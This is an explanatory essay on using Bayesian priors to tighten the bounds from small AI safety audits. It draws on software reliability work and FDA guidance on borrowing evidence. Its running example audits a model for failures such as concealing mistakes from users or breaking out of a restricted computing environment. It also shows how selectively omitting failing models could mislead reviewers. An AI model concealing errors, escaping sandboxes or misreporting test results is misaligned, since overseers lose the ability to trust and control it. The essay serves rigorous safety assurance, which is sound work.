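# Bayesian assurance for AI safety cases: when prior evidence can tighten the bounds from small audits, and what medical device regulation teaches

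## Why do small safety audits leave wide bounds, and what could a prior add?

Bayesian assurance uses Bayesian statistics to judge whether a system is safe enough, combining test results with earlier evidence. Engineers have studied it since at least the early 1990s for software whose failure can kill people, and medical device regulators accept a related method in clinical trials. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same problem as those engineers. They can test a model a few hundred times for a dangerous behaviour, find nothing, and still be unable to show that the behaviour is rare. Earlier evidence might help, such as the same safety fix having worked on other models or a good argument for why the failure cannot occur.

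### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer normally writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone starts by presuming the system is unsafe. A list of completed tests is not a safety case, because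 the developer must also explain why the results show that the system is safe enough.

AI companies have begun to ask this of themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the layers of protection, such as sandboxing and monitoring, that the company uses between a model's training and its public release. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The Japanese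 news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is inadequate. Governments have been more tentative. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it said it did not seek to impose requirements on developers.

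Much of the evidence in such a case comes from audits. An audit is a set of tests of one AI system for a specified failure, such as concealing a mistake from the user or breaking out of a restricted computing environment. An audit is clean if it finds no failures. Outside organisations increasingly do this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

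An audit can help measure the failure probability, which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen case from its intended use. Suppose a model has shown a serious failure and its developer has changed the training to remove it. An auditor runs 300 independent scenarios on the changed model and sees no failures. The developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Do 300 clean tests support that?

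### What 300 clean tests can show

A run of 300 clean tests does not show that a model fails in less than 0.1% of cases. If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that failed in 5% of cases would have about a two in ten million chance of passing all 300. A model that failed in exactly 0.1% of cases, the limit of the claim, would have a 74% chance. Such an audit can hardly distinguish a model just inside the limit from one just outside it. Even a model with a failure rate five times the limit would pass more than a fifth of the time.

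The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 300 the bound is 0.99%, roughly ten times the figure the developer wants to claim. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and this shortcut is known as the rule of three. Solving the equation for n shows that a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean tests.

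In this calculation, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were above 0.99%, fewer than 5 audits in 100 would find no failures. This describes the auditing procedure, though people often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular model's failure probability is below 0.99%. When an audit finds no failures, the width of the bound depends only on the number of tests, so a model whose true failure probability is zero can still have a wide bound.

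Running 3,000 tests may be feasible with cheap, automatically scored questions, but it is much harder when each scenario needs a realistic environment, many steps of work by the model and an expert to read the result. The scenarios must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 situations would not qualify. Even a model that meets the claim can fail the audit by chance. With a failure probability of 0.05%, half what the claim allows, a model would get through 2,995 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. A model therefore has to be several times safer than the claim requires to have a reasonable chance of passing.

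Severe failures require tighter bounds because society tolerates them only at very low rates. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many clean tests, so a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 and a bound of 0.001% takes 300,000. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If people used such a system a million times a year, each use would have to carry a risk below one in ten trillion, and showing that by testing alone would take about thirty trillion clean tests.

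### An older version of the problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, where catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours. They asked what can be concluded when a program runs for some time without failing.

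Their model treats failures as arriving at random at a constant but unknown rate. The observer's initial opinion about that rate takes the form of a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with two parameters a and b. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance, represented by a = 1 and b = 0, this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so t₀ failure-free hours support only a 50:50 chance of t₀ more. To have even odds that the aircraft software would run for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

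Almost the same reasoning applies to tests that come one at a time. An auditor with no prior opinion who has seen 300 clean tests should give even odds that the next 301 will be clean. If the developer releases the model after those 300 tests and users bring it 10,000 cases, the auditor should expect about a 3% chance that none of them fails.

Fixing failures as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini studied test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so later repairs require more testing and bring less improvement. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They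 saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. For the AI developer, tests run before the model was retrained therefore do not automatically count towards the 3,000, and if a failure during the audit leads to another round of retraining, the count restarts at zero.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, an assessor could not assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence. The plant's designers had to achieve the remaining safety by other means.

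### What a prior does to the numbers

Engineers in established industries rely on more than final tests to show that a product is safe. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash during testing is only one part of the argument. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on what developers observe at release. If a safety case should include other evidence, Bayes' theorem offers a way to quantify how much that evidence adds.

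Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe a person's beliefs about the unknown failure probability, p. The prior is this distribution before the new data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior at each value of p is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed data at that value. Values of p that make the observed data more likely therefore gain probability relative to values that make them less likely.

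For tests that end in either a failure or no failure, the convenient prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

With a = b = 1, both factors equal 1, so every value of p gets equal weight. This flat prior is a common way to represent having no opinion. The probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n, so multiplying the prior by it adds n to the exponent of (1 − p) and turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + n). Each failed test would add 1 to a instead of b.

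The flat prior and the 300 clean tests give Beta(1, 301). Under Beta(1, m), the probability that p lies below some value x is 1 − (1 − x)^m, and setting this to 95% gives an upper bound of 0.99%. The flat prior acts like one additional clean test, so the bound barely differs from the earlier one. But anyone who accepts the prior can now say there is a 95% probability that this model's failure probability lies below the bound. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach partly because it yields a direct probability for the event of interest. They added that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs.

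Now suppose the developer has already applied the same fix to other models, and those models had no failures in 3,000 tests. Counting data from other studies, devices or models in the current analysis is called borrowing. If each earlier test counts as much as a new one, the posterior becomes Beta(1, 3301) and the upper bound falls to 0.09%, which is low enough to support the claim of 0.1%.

| Tests counted | Distribution of p | 95% upper bound | Probability that p is below 0.1% |
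|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.1% |
| The 300 audit tests | Beta(1, 301) | 0.99% | 26% |
| The 3,000 earlier tests | Beta(1, 3001) | 0.0998% | 95.03% |
| All 3,300 | Beta(1, 3301) | 0.091% | 96.3% |

The bound is eleven times tighter without any additional testing. But the third row of the table should worry a reviewer. At full weight, the earlier tests narrowly satisfy the claim before anyone has tested the new model, so the claim doesn't depend on the audit.

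Borrowed tests can outweigh the audit even when it goes badly. Suppose the auditor had found three failures in the 300 scenarios, a rate of 1%. The upper bound would be about 2.6% from the audit alone. Adding the 3,000 borrowed tests at full weight would lower it to 0.23%, less than a quarter of the failure rate observed in the audit. The formula treats all 3,300 tests as tests of a single system, so it cannot account for differences between the new model and the old ones.

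### When are other models relevant?

The elevenfold gain therefore depends entirely on how relevant the 3,000 tests are. Statisticians call this kind of relevance exchangeability. Studies or systems are exchangeable for an analyst who has no information to predict which will do better or worse. The systems can differ, because exchangeability describes what the analyst knows about them. Removing the names from a list of exchangeable models would take away nothing the analyst could use. If the analyst knows that the new model is far larger than the others, or that it runs software unattended while the others only answered questions, the models are not exchangeable without some adjustment.

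Exchangeability justifies using the old models' tests to learn about the new one, but not counting those tests at full weight. Ten hospitals may be exchangeable to a patient who knows nothing about them and still have very different death rates. Full weight requires the stronger assumption that every model with the fix has the same failure probability. An analyst who finds this assumption too strong can count each borrowed test as less than one new test, which is called discounting.

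Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about how much engineers could learn about new software from evidence about earlier products. A new product may differ from its predecessors in a way nobody has seen before, and engineers had no accepted measure of similarity between two programs or between the processes that produced them. For example, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to quantify how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a system that carries out the pilot's commands in flight.

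They also counted differently. Suppose that a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in every one of n past projects. Starting from a flat prior, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which after ten successes is 11/12, or about 92%. The unit in this calculation is the project, however many hours of testing each one received. Carried over to the AI example, the difference is considerable. If all 3,000 earlier tests came from one model, the fix has one success behind it, and the formula gives 2/3. If they came from ten models, it gives 11/12. The beta calculation returns a bound of 0.09% in both situations, since it registers only the total number of tests. (The fractions are also generous to the fix, because they assume that 300 clean tests would be enough to establish a success on each of the ten models.)

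For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini expected only modest help from combining different kinds of evidence. A good record for the programming method and a long failure-free test would together make an observer more confident than either alone, but not dramatically so. They calculated that an observer who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must in effect have believed that figure before the test. They accepted strong priors in principle if these had a scientific foundation, but they did not think the usual claims for programming methods had one.

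This pessimism may not fully carry over to AI. The aircraft requirement was several orders of magnitude beyond what testing could show, whereas the AI developer in the example is short by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that formal ways of combining evidence might help to certify "slightly higher levels of dependability", and a factor of ten could perhaps count as slight on their scale. An AI developer can also apply one fix to many models and test each of them thousands of times, which makers of flight software could rarely do. Still, the objection about similarity applies whatever the target. The developer has 300 tests of the model people will use and 3,000 tests of other models, and would need to justify treating the models as the same.

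## What prior evidence do medical regulators accept?

Medical regulators have spent more than 25 years deciding when results from other studies can support a claim about a new product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. Companies support their applications with clinical trials, but suitable patients can be scarce and a trial can take years, so a company with relevant earlier results has good reason to want to use those results as evidence. FDA allows companies to do so in some cases and has published its conditions.

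### The two FDA documents

FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) covers devices. FDA issued a draft in May 2006 and the final version in February 2010. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), released as a draft on 9 January 2026, covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA issues guidance on use of Bayesian methods to support drug development*, reported that this release fulfilled a promise FDA had made at the sixth renewal of the law under which drug companies pay fees towards product reviews.

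The public had 60 days to comment on the 2026 document. FDA's short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), also labels it "draft guidance", and no final version appears to exist as of December 2026.

Neither document is binding. Both describe FDA's current thinking, and "should" marks a recommendation. A company may use another method if it satisfies the law, and following the recommendations does not guarantee approval. They still matter in practice, because the people who wrote them work alongside the people who review applications. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) warns companies against reading the 2026 draft as simply announcing that "Bayes is allowed". In Ji's reading, FDA expects a company to justify its prior, state in advance what will count as success and work out how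 often its method would give wrong answers.

Other regulators had already accepted the principle. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points to an international guideline on trial statistics, in effect since 1998, that permits Bayesian methods when the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. Another international guideline, finalised in 2024, supports using Bayesian methods to extend results from one age group to another in developing medicines for children.

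### Why devices came first

Device makers were using Bayesian methods in applications to FDA by the late 1990s. In its 2010 guidance, FDA explained why these methods suit devices. Most devices act physically, and their effects are usually confined to one part of the body. A stent, for example, holds an artery open where a doctor inserts it. Manufacturers also tend to improve devices in small steps, so if a new stent differs from the last one only in a minor detail, doctors can often use the old one to predict how the new one will perform. A drug, by contrast, travels through the whole body, and even a slight change to its formulation can have effects that are hard to predict.

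There were practical reasons too. Manufacturers replace devices quickly, so a device may be outdated before a long trial of it ends. US law also requires FDA to consider the least burdensome appropriate way for a company to show that a device works. And by the 1990s, new algorithms and faster computers could handle Bayesian calculations that had previously been too demanding.

Between 1999 and 2022, FDA approved 47 devices whose applications relied on a Bayesian design or Bayesian statistics, 15 of them before it issued the 2010 guidance and 32 afterwards. Nineteen were cardiovascular devices and 15 were orthopaedic. These figures overstate how often FDA has accepted borrowed evidence, because most of the companies used Bayesian methods for something else. For example, the makers of INTERFIX, a spinal implant approved in 1999, used a Bayesian forecast of the implant's success rate to end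 their trial early, without using any prior information.

AI models resemble medical devices in that developers often release a new version that differs only modestly from the last. But retraining a model to remove one failure is more like a drug than a stent, because its effects are rarely local. The same network produces all of the model's behaviour, so an adjustment aimed at one behaviour can alter others.

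### Which sources count, and when a company may use them

The 2010 guidance lists four possible sources of prior information: overseas trials, patient registries (databases that track people with a particular condition or device), clinical data on very similar products, and pilot studies. The 2026 draft adds laboratory and animal research, studies of how the body processes a drug, and consensus statements by professional bodies. In both documents, FDA prefers priors that come directly from data and is more cautious about those based on expert opinion.

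FDA acknowledged in 2010 that relevant data may belong to someone who refuses to share it. AI developers have the same problem because a company can usually obtain detailed test results only for its own models. The 3,000 earlier tests in the running example would therefore probably come from one developer's products, which may share weaknesses as well as strengths.

In its 2026 draft, FDA also asks drug companies for a strong justification for borrowing that considers whether they could feasibly manage without it. Most proposals so far have concerned children or people with rare diseases, because a company may be unable to recruit enough of them for a conventional trial.

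An AI developer would often find this requirement hard to meet. The developer in the example could run about 2,700 more scenarios on the new model instead of borrowing evidence. To justify borrowing, it would have to show that realistic, independent scenarios are too costly or too scarce.

### What makes earlier evidence relevant

Once a company has a reason to borrow, FDA's reviewers compare the earlier studies with the new one. The table lists the main points of comparison, each with a matching question an auditor could ask about the 3,000 earlier tests.

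| Point of comparison | What FDA's reviewers consider | Question for the AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which patients could enter each study | Did the earlier scenarios represent the same uses? |
| Endpoint | Which outcome counted as success or harm | Did the earlier tests look for the same failure? |
| Measurement | How staff assessed that outcome | Did graders apply the same standard? |
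| Recency | Whether medical care has changed since | Have the models' tools or safeguards changed since? |
| Study design | Whether the study had a randomised comparison group | Did the developer also test the models without the fix? |
| Patient-level data | Whether the company has each patient's record | Can the auditor read each transcript? |

Study design matters because a comparison usually transfers better than a single rate. When researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, other influences on the patients act on both groups, so much of their effect cancels out of the difference between the groups. A success rate from one group also depends on how ill the patients were and how well their hospitals cared for them. In the 2026 draft, FDA therefore noted that borrowing from randomised comparisons typically takes fewer and more plausible assumptions.

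The 3,000 clean tests come from a single group. If the developer never tested the old models without the fix, nobody can tell how much of their good record is due to the fix, because they might have passed anyway. A developer who ran the same scenarios before and after the fix, and saw failures fall from 5% to none, would have better evidence about the fix's effect. That evidence would still not establish how often the new model fails.

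FDA prefers individual patients' records to published averages because analysts can use them to correct for known differences between trials. Suppose patients in the new trial are healthier than those in an old one. With individual records, an analyst can estimate how health affected the outcome in each trial and adjust for it. With only averages from the old trial, the analyst can estimate this effect only in the new trial and must assume it was the same in the old one. FDA pointed out in 2010 that nobody can test this assumption. Similarly, an auditor who receives only the statement "3,000 tests, no failures" cannot find out whether the earlier scenarios were easier than the new ones.

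### Could anyone predict the difference?

Even when every row of the table looks satisfactory, someone has to judge whether the studies are exchangeable. The 2010 guidance makes this a practical test by giving clinicians, engineers and statisticians each a question to answer.

Clinicians consider whether the earlier trials were similar enough to the new one in design and conduct. They should have no reason to expect the results to differ systematically in a particular direction. Engineers consider whether any change in the device's design or manufacture would significantly alter its performance on the outcome in question. A new casing might affect the risk of infection but not battery life, so two devices can be exchangeable for one outcome but not another. Statisticians have to agree on a suitable model, which they should develop with the clinicians and engineers.

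The FDA gave the example of two earlier trials in which 5% and 7% of patients suffered a particular harm. The new trial is exchangeable with them if nobody has information suggesting that its rate will be below 5%, between 5% and 7%, or above 7%.

In its 2026 draft, FDA gave an example of patient groups that are not exchangeable. If a cancer drug attacks a particular molecule, doctors would expect it to work better in patients whose tumours carry that molecule, so they could guess which of two results came from which group.

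An AI developer might fail this test because of its own claims. Companies usually present a new model as more capable than the last, and often as safer. If the developer's engineers expect the new model to fail less often, they have predicted a direction, so the models are not exchangeable. Borrowing from worse models would tend to make the developer's estimate too cautious. It would be more troubling if greater capability brought more failures of the kind under test, for example because the new model is better at finding ways out of a restricted computing environment. Treating the models as exchangeable would then make the upper bound too low.

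Statisticians can sometimes borrow from evidence that differs in a predictable way by building the known difference into their model and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. For example, researchers planning a trial of a multiple sclerosis drug in children wanted to use results from adults, so they modelled how the yearly relapse rate changes with age. This made the adult results more relevant to younger patients. An AI developer could try the same with model size or the amount of training, but would need results from enough models to estimate the relationship.

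A company that passes the test still cannot simply pool the old patients with the new ones. FDA's usual approach treats patients as exchangeable within each study and the studies as exchangeable with one another, which allows the true rates to vary from study to study. How much weight to give the earlier results is a separate decision.

Once the new results arrive, analysts can sometimes check the judgement that the studies are exchangeable. They find the smallest gap between the new study's rate and the rate in any earlier study. If earlier studies had rates of 4%, 5% and 7% and the new one has 12%, the gap is 5 percentage points. They then calculate how often a gap at least that large would arise if the studies were exchangeable. If such a gap would be very rare, the assumption is probably wrong.

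This check would be almost useless for a clean audit. Neither the old models nor the new one had any failures, so the gap between their observed failure rates is zero. It would often be zero even if the new model were much worse, since a model that fails in 0.5% of cases still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. When failures are this rare, experts' poor judgement is hard to correct from test results.

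### Rules against choosing favourable studies

FDA told device makers to include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones, because a company that chooses its own prior evidence may be tempted to leave out disappointing results. Reviewers consider whether the chosen studies are representative and why the company included or excluded each study. Disclosure is partly a legal requirement, since a company that needs FDA's permission to test an unapproved device on patients must submit a complete report of earlier investigations.

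The 2026 draft has more detailed recommendations. A company should write down its criteria for including evidence before it starts searching, and should look for evidence against the treatment as well as for it. It should then describe every source it used or excluded, and explain each exclusion. FDA also suggests that it can help to choose the method of borrowing before anyone involved has seen the results of the trials they will borrow from.

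In the running example, selective reporting could hide a failure rate twice the limit in the developer's claim. Suppose a model still fails in 0.2% of cases after the fix. It has about a 55% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. If the developer applied the fix to 18 such models and tested each 300 times, about ten would have no failures, and the other eight would have about eleven between them. By leaving out those eight, the developer could truthfully report 3,000 tests without a failure, which would give an upper bound of 0.1%. A reviewer couldn't detect the omission from the 3,000 results alone and would need a list of every model that received the fix.

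Excluding a model can also be legitimate, for example if one of the eight had a faulty version of the fix or its tests contained an error. But a developer can nearly always find such a reason after seeing a failure, so FDA wants companies to set the criteria in advance.

The same concern applies to the choice of prior and statistical model, which can change the decision reached from the same data. The 2010 guidance therefore calls for agreement on both before the trial begins, since changing them later may undermine the results. FDA also advises against switching between conventional and Bayesian analyses during a trial, because a company could choose whichever gave the better answer. In the 2026 draft, FDA recognised that a company may need to reanalyse earlier data so that its definitions match the new trial, but warned that the new analysis could fit results that were high by chance. An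 AI developer would run this risk if it revised its definition of a failure after reading the earlier transcripts.

FDA encourages companies to discuss their prior evidence with the agency before a trial starts. For devices, the law provides for formal meetings where the two sides can reach agreement. Discussions can take several rounds, and the 2026 draft advises drug companies to plan time for them. Even then, the outside experts who advise FDA can question a prior that its staff accepted. AI developers generally have no regulator to make such an agreement with. An independent assessor could partly fill this role if the developer handed over its prior and the full list of earlier tests before the audit began.

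### How borrowing has worked in practice

REBYOTA is a preparation of gut bacteria from donated human stool. Doctors give it as a single rectal dose after antibiotic treatment to prevent another infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The developer had trouble recruiting patients for its final, phase 3 trial. FDA recommended that it borrow data from an earlier phase 2 trial, according to *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products*. Both trials studied the same product, compared it with a placebo and had similar designs, so the evidence met most of the tests of relevance.

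In the phase 3 trial, 180 patients received REBYOTA and 87 received a placebo. Treatment counted as a success if the diarrhoea did not return within eight weeks. *Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults* reports success rates of 71% with REBYOTA and 62% with the placebo in phase 3 alone. Adding the phase 2 data changed these estimates to 70% and 58%, which raised the estimated benefit from 9 to 12 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 23.3). Most of the change came from the placebo group, where the extra data had more effect because the group was smaller.

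The posterior probability that REBYOTA was better than the placebo was 0.986, above the 0.975 that FDA required. A rough calculation from the phase 3 percentages alone, with flat priors, gives a little over 0.9, so the trial would probably have missed the threshold without borrowing. FDA approved the product in 2022.

Borrowing data from a similar trial can also repeat its weaknesses. *Clostridioides difficile infections; new treatments and future perspectives* raises the possibility that some of the many phase 3 patients diagnosed with a genetic test had no active infection. This could have affected success rates in both groups. If the phase 2 trial had the same problem, adding its data would have made the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

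One of the earliest cases is a device, the TRANSCAN breast scanner, which FDA approved in 1999. In the 2010 guidance, FDA cited it as a success for the Bayesian approach. The company combined the results of three clinical studies, which reduced the number of patients it needed to show that the scanner was effective.

A later cardiovascular case is closer to a safety audit, because the company wanted to show that a rate of harm lay below a limit. It sought approval for a new use of a device already on the market. Doctors had been using the device this way without official approval, so registries already held records of their patients' outcomes. The company had data on 290 patients from its own study, which had no comparison group, and on 987 more from outside the study.

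The analysts compared the two sets of patients on 17 characteristics recorded before treatment. They dropped 46 outside patients who were too unlike those in the study and sorted everyone else into five groups of similar people. Outside patients counted for more in the groups where the two sets were more alike. The company had to show a probability above 95% that fewer than 36% of patients would suffer an adverse event within a year. The calculated probability was 96.9%, and FDA approved the new use.

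This is the same kind of claim as the AI developer's, but the circumstances were much more favourable. The limit was 36%, compared with 0.1% in the AI example, so a few hundred patients could provide a good deal of information on their own. The outside patients had also received the same device, whereas the AI developer wants to borrow from different models.

FDA has accepted evidence from a different population when there was a good biological reason. The company behind empagliflozin and linagliptin, two drugs for type 2 diabetes, had already tested both in adults. When it applied to extend their use to children, it borrowed the adult results in analyses that supported the main ones. Its statisticians used the earlier studies to model how patients respond to the drugs, then predicted the children's responses from their measurements at the start of the trial.

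FDA's reviewers recognised that the disease progresses differently in children. According to FDA's 2026 draft, they still considered the adult evidence relevant because the underlying disease process is similar. Of these cases, this is the closest to the AI developer's position. The fix corresponds to the drug, and the new model corresponds to a new kind of patient. The developer would need comparable grounds for believing that the failure has the same cause in the new model as in the old ones, and that the fix acts on that cause.

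## How much weight may prior evidence carry?

Even if reviewers accept that the 3,000 earlier tests are relevant to the new model, they still have to decide how much each test should count. In its 2026 draft, FDA explained why full weight is often too much, using the example of a drug that already works in adults. If a company applied the adult results to children at full weight, those results alone would typically meet the success criterion before any child entered a trial, and they would often outweigh whatever results the children's trial produced. FDA therefore considers it more reasonable to expect a similar benefit in children, but with more uncertainty.

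Statisticians discount old data in two main ways. With static discounting, the analyst fixes the weight before seeing the new data. With dynamic discounting, the weight depends on how well the old and new data agree. Both involve a trade-off. *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026) describes it in terms of "drift", the difference between the old studies' true rate and the new one's. Borrowing heavily from the old data helps a great deal if the drift is small but does serious damage if it is large, while borrowing lightly helps less but over a wider range of drift.

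### Fixing the discount in advance

The standard static method is the power prior, which *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) traces to work by Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. The analyst takes the probability of the old data at each value of p and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ initial prior × (probability of old data)^a × probability of new data.

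In the running example, the probability of the 3,000 earlier clean tests is (1 − p)^3000. Raising this to the power a gives (1 − p)^(3000a), which is the probability of 3000a clean tests. Every old test counts in full when a is 1, ten old tests count as one new test when a is 0.1, and the old tests don't count at all when a is 0. With a flat initial prior and a clean audit of 300 tests, the posterior is Beta(1, 301 + 3000a).

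The upper bound is about 0.09% with a power of 1, 0.50% with a power of 0.1 and 0.99% with a power of 0. The power must be at least 0.90 to support the developer's claim of 0.1%. The developer would have to argue that a test of a different model is worth at least nine-tenths of a test of the model people will use.

FDA describes the power prior as simple to implement and "seemingly intuitive", but its discount stays the same however many failures the audit finds. Suppose the auditor finds three failures in 300 scenarios, so the audit alone gives a bound of 2.6%. With a power of 0.1, the old tests still lower the bound to about 1.3%, although the failures are good reason to doubt that those tests apply.

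According to Viele, FDA's device centre often prefers static methods, while its drug and biologics centres encourage methods that can respond to disagreement between prior and new data. He considers the device centre's preference somewhat justified because devices develop in small steps. That reason applies less well to retrained AI models.

### Letting the new data set the discount

FDA's 2026 draft says that many companies use dynamic methods because these usually give more accurate estimates when old and new data disagree. Such disagreement is called prior-data conflict, meaning that the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. FDA wants companies to simulate a plausible range of conflicts before the trial, including the case where the treatment has no effect.

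The mixture prior is the simplest dynamic method. The analyst combines an informative component, built from the old data, with a cautious component that represents what to believe if the old data turn out not to apply:

prior = w × informative component + (1 − w) × cautious component.

The weight w can be read as the probability that the old data apply. After the new data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates it to

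w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the informative and cautious components gave to the observed result before anyone saw it. The component that predicted the result better gains weight.

Suppose the developer allows an even chance that the 3,000 old tests are irrelevant, by giving equal weight to the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and to Beta(1, 3001), which is the flat prior plus the old tests. After a clean audit of 300 tests, the upper bound is about 0.092%, almost the same as with no discounting. Under a Beta(1, m) prior, the probability that n tests are all clean is m/(m + n), so the informative component gave a clean audit a probability of 3001/3301, or 91%. The flat component gave it only 1/301, or 0.33%, because under a flat prior every number of failures from 0 to 300 is equally likely. The clean audit therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the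 old tests by 274 and raises their weight from 50% to 99.6%.

The mixture does respond if the audit finds enough failures. The table compares it with the audit alone under a flat prior.

| Failures in 300 tests | Final weight of the old tests | Upper bound with the mixture | Upper bound from the audit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.092% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 96% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 69% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
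| 3 | 17% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The old tests lose most of their weight only after three failures in the audit. At that point the mixture gives nearly the same answer as the audit alone, which is much better protection than the power prior offered. The result for one failure is less reassuring, because the mixture puts the upper bound at 0.18% even though the auditor has seen a failure rate of 0.33%.

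With two failures, the posterior has two peaks, giving a 69% probability that the old tests apply and the failure probability is near 0.1%, and a 31% probability that they don't and it is nearer 1%. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) treats a strongly two-peaked posterior as a sign of unresolved conflict and warns that it makes decisions harder, since a single interval or average describes it badly. An auditor in this position would do better to report both possibilities and run more tests.

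A dynamic discount lowers the weight of prior evidence only when the new data visibly conflict with it, and a small audit that finds no failures shows no conflict. If a model fails in 0.5% of cases, five times the developer's limit, an audit of 300 scenarios has only a 19% chance of finding three or more failures. More than half the time it will find one failure or none, and the old tests will keep at least 96% of the weight.

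### Choosing the cautious component

FDA says the main difficulty with a mixture is choosing the weight. For rare failures, the choice of cautious component can matter even more.

The flat prior is a poor alternative to the developer's hypothesis. It implies an average failure probability of 50%, and hardly any reviewer fears that a safety-trained model fails half the time. The realistic worry is that the fix worked less well on this model and left a failure rate of, say, 1%. The old tests look good when compared with a flat prior because the flat prior gives a clean audit such a low probability.

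Beta(1, 99) is closer to the realistic worry, since its average is 1%. It gives a clean audit a probability of 99/399, or 25%, so a clean audit no longer decides between it and the old tests. In an equal mixture with the old tests, it keeps 21% of the weight after a clean audit, and the upper bound rises to about 0.36%. The mixture also responds faster to failures, with a single failure cutting the old tests' weight to 31% and raising the bound to about 1.1%.

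This protection has a drawback, because Beta(1, 99) is itself a claim about the model. It carries the same information as a flat prior followed by 98 clean tests. With the audit but no old tests, it would give a bound of 0.75%, compared with 0.99% from a flat prior. The developer would need reason to think that even a partly successful fix leaves a rate of around 1% rather than 10%.

Statisticians know the general problem as Lindley's paradox. A very vague component spreads its probability so thinly that almost any result favours the competing component. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, demonstrated this with a hypothetical trial that borrowed earlier results for its comparison group. When they made the cautious component almost infinitely wide, the old data kept their full weight however badly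 the new results disagreed. Weru and colleagues saw a milder version in simulations with 20 new patients and 15 old ones. The old data kept a high weight even under moderate conflict when the cautious component was very wide, but lost weight sooner when it carried only as much information as one patient's data.

Many analysts use a component of that modest strength for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. For yes-or-no outcomes, Weru and colleagues name the flat prior and the similar Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), as the standard choices. These may be reasonable when investigators expect a success rate between 20% and 80%. In an audit for rare failures, the flat prior is about the easiest alternative to outperform that a developer could choose.

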